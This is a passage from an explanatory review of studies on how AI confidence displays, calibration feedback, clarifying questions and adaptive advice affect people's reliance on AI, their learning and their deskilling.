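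Users who also state how sure they are can compare their confidence with the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 people had answered first and the AI disagreed. They switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and 35.9% when it was at the highest. Answering first therefore seems to help people keep the answers they are confident in, including wrong ones.

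People who give their own estimate before seeing the AI's are still influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved on average about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. A pathologist who said 40% and then saw 60% would typically end up near 50%. Splitting the difference works well if the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate, but poorly if the AI is much less accurate.

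None of these studies tested people afterwards on new cases without the AI.

### When the chatbot becomes available

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) comes closer to ordinary chatbot use. Its 393 participants took the role of city councillors and wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to clean up water it had polluted. They had seven documents of varying quality and either 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to have a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. Essays earned points for valid arguments and for citing and evaluating sources. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory.

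| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall score (out of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With only 10 minutes, people who got the chatbot late did worst, and many had no time to use it well. With 30 minutes, people who worked alone first tended to write better essays, though the differences between individual groups could be due to chance. Late access also made essays less one-sided. The gap between arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.42 with late access and 4.41 without the chatbot, though both groups made about as many arguments overall.

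Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered less on the unaided memory test than those who never had it, and correctly judged the trustworthiness of fewer sources (34% against 44%). The questions covered documents they had just seen, so the results don't show a lasting loss of skill. People rated their own critical thinking about the same regardless of when they had the chatbot, so they may not have noticed what they had missed.

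### Reports on the user's own record

Another approach is to show people how well their confidence has matched their accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) first tested whether seeing an AI's confidence would be enough. Among 94 people predicting incomes, seeing it did not improve the match between their own confidence and accuracy. It was associated with fewer errors when the AI was wrong but more errors when the AI was right.

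The researchers then asked 241 people to make the same kind of prediction without AI. One group first made 20 practice predictions, saw the right answers, and received a report comparing their accuracy with their confidence. A second group had to explain why each prediction might be wrong, a third bet on their predictions, and a fourth had no help.

All three methods improved accuracy. Only the report and the search for counterarguments improved calibration, and people found searching for counterarguments more demanding. The report took extra time but did not make the task less pleasant. People without help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two groups whose calibration improved rated theirs. The group with reports had seen 20 more right answers than the group without help, so practice may explain some of its improvement.

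In a further experiment, 117 people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Those who had received a report were better calibrated before they saw the AI's advice, and 78% of their first answers were right. Their own judgment had improved, though the researchers measured this minutes after the training. Once they saw the advice, they made fewer errors when the AI was right than people without a report, but no fewer when it was wrong.

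The reports made people more likely to go with the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, but led to more errors when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. Even a well-calibrated user therefore needs an assistant that is more likely to hedge when its answer is wrong.

Nobody in these experiments received reports regularly over months. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training, nearly all the improvement came after the first report, so later reports might mainly keep people from slipping back.

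*Designing Against Deskilling* tested feedback on how people used an AI, rather than on their calibration, and included a test taken without help. In the study, 704 people practised fractions, and most could ask an assistant for guidance, an intermediate result or the full answer. After each problem, some read a short description of how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their practice. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer reached with no more than guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer.

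| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with reports | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Among the groups with AI, the reports reliably reduced requests for full answers and improved unaided scores, while the points did neither. The test came straight after practice and used the same kinds of calculation, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts or carries over to other kinds.

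*Beyond Access* (2026) shows why practice scores can mislead. Statistics students who used a language model in a guided way did no better than others during practice. On a later quiz without help, they scored 23 points higher than students who had not used one and 16 points higher than those who had used one freely, though the second difference could be due to chance. The researchers grouped students by whether and how they used the model, so more diligent students may have ended up in the guided group.

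### Hedges that name the doubtful claim

A user can't tell what to check from a hedge such as "I'm not certain". In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that marks doubtful claims in a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. For a sentence about someone's legal career, for example, the user might need to check the city, the firm and the number of firms separately.

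They compared it with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Eighteen people each used both displays to prepare AI-written texts for a teammate, and could make only five checks per text.

| | Simple labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on claims with no error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments | 62.5% | 72.5% (could be chance) |
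| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

With the tool, people worked faster, wasted fewer checks and found the task easier, but their judgments weren't reliably more accurate. They took its main suggestion for how to check a claim less than half the time, so they weren't simply obeying it. Thirteen people said it drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right. But six worried about losing track of the text as a whole, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts carefully.

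Much of the saving came from participants no longer having to decide which claims to doubt. This helps with a teammate's deadline, but users might lose the skill of deciding for themselves. The explanations could teach that skill if people learned from them what doubtful claims tend to look like. Either effect is possible, because Mei and colleagues did not test participants on a new text without the tool. In the medical experiment described earlier, marking uncertainty at each step of the reasoning reduced outside checking.

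### Clarifying questions

An assistant can also ask the user a question before it answers. For example, it might ask someone buying a smart lock whether they want to install it themselves. This involves the user, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that being asked can make users less careful afterwards.

Each of 180 participants faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, with a list of requirements. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. Two of the three recommendations each broke one requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

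| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, though they didn't trust the assistant more in general. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fitted their stated preferences. But they accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault involved something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% otherwise. People may have felt less need to check the delivery date after the assistant respected their wish to install the lock themselves.

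Questions that ask for a judgment might work differently from questions about preferences. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's answer made them better at spotting flawed claims. In their own experiment, Zheng and colleagues measured people only while they were using the assistant.

### Advice chosen for what the user will learn

Chen and colleagues describe what education researchers call the assistance dilemma. Too little help leaves learners stuck, and too much replaces the thinking they need to practise. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) model a version of this dilemma mathematically in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*.

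In the model, an AI chooses which medical tests a doctor sees, and the doctor estimates a patient's risk from the results. Each test has a true weight, a, but the doctor believes the weight is h. Hiding a test adds a² to the average squared error, because the doctor lacks its information. Showing it adds (a − h)² instead, because the doctor may give it the wrong weight.

Suppose three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The first test is the most informative, but the doctor overrates it so much that showing it adds 0.25 to the error, while hiding it adds only 0.09. For a single patient, the AI should show only the second and third tests. But if the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, whether to show the first test depends on how many patients there will be.

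| Tests shown | Error, first patient | Error, each later patient | Total for three patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 |

Teaching the doctor gives the lower total from the third patient on. Noti and colleagues add a patience parameter, δ, which sets how much each patient counts compared with the one before. In this example, showing all three tests is better over an endless series of patients if δ is above 0.64. In an emergency, the AI should rely on what the doctor already understands.

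An AI that adapts to the user in this way holds back information, and Noti and colleagues acknowledge that this can become manipulation. Few people would object to a weather app that shows humidity instead of the more informative dew point because users understand humidity better. Leading a doctor to order an invasive test that is less informative than another would be harder to defend.

The best plan also changes when test results are correlated. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) prove that the AI should then vary what it shows at first and settle on a fixed set later. They give the example of a doctor whose AI always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures for suspected pneumonia. The doctor never learns how much oxygen levels matter, and so misjudges them when inferring them from the other results.

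Both models assume that users see the outcome of every case and learn from it, which chatbot users rarely do. Neither paper tested its model on people. A more encouraging result comes from an earlier experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), where advising people only when advice was likely to help led to better decisions than advising them every time, and also helped them learn.

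*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested the trade-off more directly. People chose suitable exercises for fictional clients, then answered new questions without AI. For each practice question, a program selected no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. One version of the program was designed to increase correct answers during practice, and another to increase correct answers on the later test.

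In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version that aimed for accuracy led to more correct answers during practice than always showing the AI's recommendation and explanation. The version that aimed for learning improved later unaided scores compared with the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people low in need for cognition. It did not reliably beat always showing the recommendation and explanation in either experiment.

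The researchers also gave the program labels showing when the AI was wrong. A real system would have to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice.

### Whether to show a softened probability

The white blood cell experiment raises the same trade-off for hedges. Beginners became better calibrated after seeing probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, but not after seeing accurate probabilities. An assistant that is 95% sure might therefore teach an overconfident beginner more by showing 80%.

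One objection is that the AI is not right 80% of the time in such cases. Another is that softening may lead to worse decisions now. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI's stated probabilities were more extreme, because they trusted it more. In the city-recognition experiment by Li and colleagues, an underconfident AI helped people less than a well-calibrated one.

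Softening probabilities can also waste effort. Accurate hedges save users time by showing them which answers to check, but users would lose that benefit if softened probabilities made every answer look worth checking.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects covert softening and proposes separating the AI's calibrated probability from the teaching signal. The calibrated probability should remain available, and designers should disclose that they have altered the number used as the teaching signal and explain why.

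This meets the objection about honesty if users understand the label. A small notice might not be enough, because people can overlook standing disclaimers. A label alone would not prevent worse decisions either. In a study by Li and colleagues, telling people that an AI was underconfident did not detectably improve their accuracy. Users would need to see the true number when they make a decision.

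But seeing the true probability could undo the effect of the softened one. Users who look only at the true probability are in the same position as the beginners who saw accurate probabilities and did not become better calibrated. Users might also learn to correct the softened number in their heads, as people did with the underconfident AI in the coloured-dots experiment. There is one hint that openness need not spoil the effect, which is that the beginners who saw the cautious probabilities became less extreme even though they knew the AI was about 94% accurate. However, they may not have noticed the mismatch, and no group saw both numbers.

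Keeping practice separate from real decisions would avoid much of the conflict. During practice sessions, where nothing is at stake, users could give their own probability and then see the teaching signal. For a real decision about a medicine or a tax return, they would see the true probability.

A designer could also make the teaching number true by changing what it describes. In the message "The model is 95% sure; people with your record are right about 70% of the time on cases like this", both probabilities can be true. The first informs the decision, and the second informs the user's confidence in their own judgment. The second would require a long record of the user's judgments, and it would encourage underconfident users to be surer instead of making everyone more cautious. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the true probability, a softened one labelled as such, or both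 true numbers, then compare the groups' decisions while using the AI and their calibration weeks later without it.
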